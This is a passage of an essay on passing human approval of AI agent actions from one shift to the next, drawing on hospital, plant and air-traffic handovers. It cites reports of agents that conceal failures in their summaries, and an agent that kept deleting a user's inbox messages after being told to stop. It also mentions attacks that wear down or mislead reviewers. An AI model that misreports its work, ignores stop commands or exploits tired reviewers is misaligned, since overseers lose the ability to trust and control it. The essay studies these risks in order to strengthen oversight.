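The line for approvals still in force serves the same purpose as the list of open permits that Piper Alpha's night shift lacked. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that some coding tools let a user grant permission for a whole session or longer. An approver's consent can therefore easily outlast her shift.

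Owen reads the form and opens the log himself. Nadia then tells him what the log can't show. She suspects the archive request would lead to the deletion she refused, only a week later. She adds that the finance manager is away until nine the next morning.

Owen reads back the goal, the refusal and the reason for it. He then says that the 212 invoices are duplicates, so only the archive drive needs checking. Nadia corrects him, saying that the agent reported this but nobody has confirmed it. Owen left out that uncertainty even though they both had the form in front of them. Owen also says that the agent will probably ask for disk space again, and that he will refuse anything that could remove the old table before finance replies.

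A speaker in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* proposes that an AI system get informed approval before a consequential action, perhaps by quizzing the approver to check that she understands. Owen's read-back serves the same purpose, with the advantage that Nadia can judge his answers because she knows what the agent has been doing.

Nadia remains the approver until she and Owen both confirm the transfer. The software then moves approval authority from her account to Owen's and records the time. During the briefing, the agent waits and neither of them approves anything unless a request can't wait. In that case, Nadia decides it and they add the decision to the briefing. A lack of response never counts as consent.

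*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends sending requests to another reviewer when the usual one is unavailable. It warns that an agent can stall indefinitely without time limits or a fallback, and advises logging each reviewer's identity and reasons. At Nadia's company, a request that nobody answers within 15 minutes could go to a named deputy and stay blocked until the deputy replies.

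The archive request should wait until morning. Waiting does little harm while the disk has room, but a mistaken approval could destroy the only correct copy of the invoices. Nadia should resist settling it at 3.55 to give Owen an empty queue. Emergency doctors who want to close cases before they leave have to chase test results, but an approver can close a request in a second by agreeing to it.

In other cases it's better to postpone the handover. If a decision is due within minutes, or the agent is halfway through a change that would leave the data unusable if it stopped, Nadia should stay until the decision is made or the change is finished. If she is too tired to judge the request, she should refuse it or pause the agent, and let Owen consider the request once he has read the log.

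### How approving AI actions differs from work on a ward or plant

An AI agent may write the record that the incoming approver relies on, whereas a patient doesn't write their own medical chart. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, including reports that conceal failures. They recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions. Even an honest summary can leave things out, as the machine-written hospital notes did.

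Hossain and colleagues therefore built a separate program that records the agent's actions without using the agent's own description of them. In a test of 120 situations in which an agent was about to break its instructions, the program detected 107. It found 69 of the 80 violations that could be recognised only from earlier steps, but only 51 when part of the record was missing. An independent log is a better basis for a handover than the agent's account, but it can also be incomplete.

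The approver may also be several steps away from the log. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, people at these companies review only a small part of what agents do, usually after other AI systems have reviewed it. When an incoming approver wants to check a briefing, both the briefing and the evidence may therefore come from software. An attacker could exploit this. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

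Speed is another difference. An agent that takes one action per second takes 600 during a ten-minute briefing, so the briefing could be out of date before it ends. Air traffic also keeps moving during a handover, but aircraft follow courses that both controllers can see and project. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person is no real safeguard if she receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change. The software therefore has to hold the action until the approver answers, not just tell her what the agent is doing.

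Instructing the agent is not enough either. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm with her before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A barrier outside the agent, like a padlock on a pump, would have worked whether or not the agent followed the instruction.

The third difference favours the approvers, because they can sometimes pause the system. Hospital staff can't pause a patient's illness, and Piper Alpha's operators could not do without both pumps for long. Pausing an agent for ten minutes while it copies records may do almost no harm. The two approvers can then talk, and the incoming one can read the log, while nothing changes. Changing approvers should therefore disrupt continuity less than changing shifts does in hospitals or plants, though nobody has measured by how much.

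An agent defending a computer network against an attack can't pause for a shift briefing, because the attacker won't stop. When an agent does pause, other agents may keep using data it has only partly changed. Passi and Singh observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. A pause can also confuse the next shift, as the interrupted startup at Texas City did. Organisations that pause agents at shift changes need to choose points where the work can safely stop, and to record exactly where it stopped.
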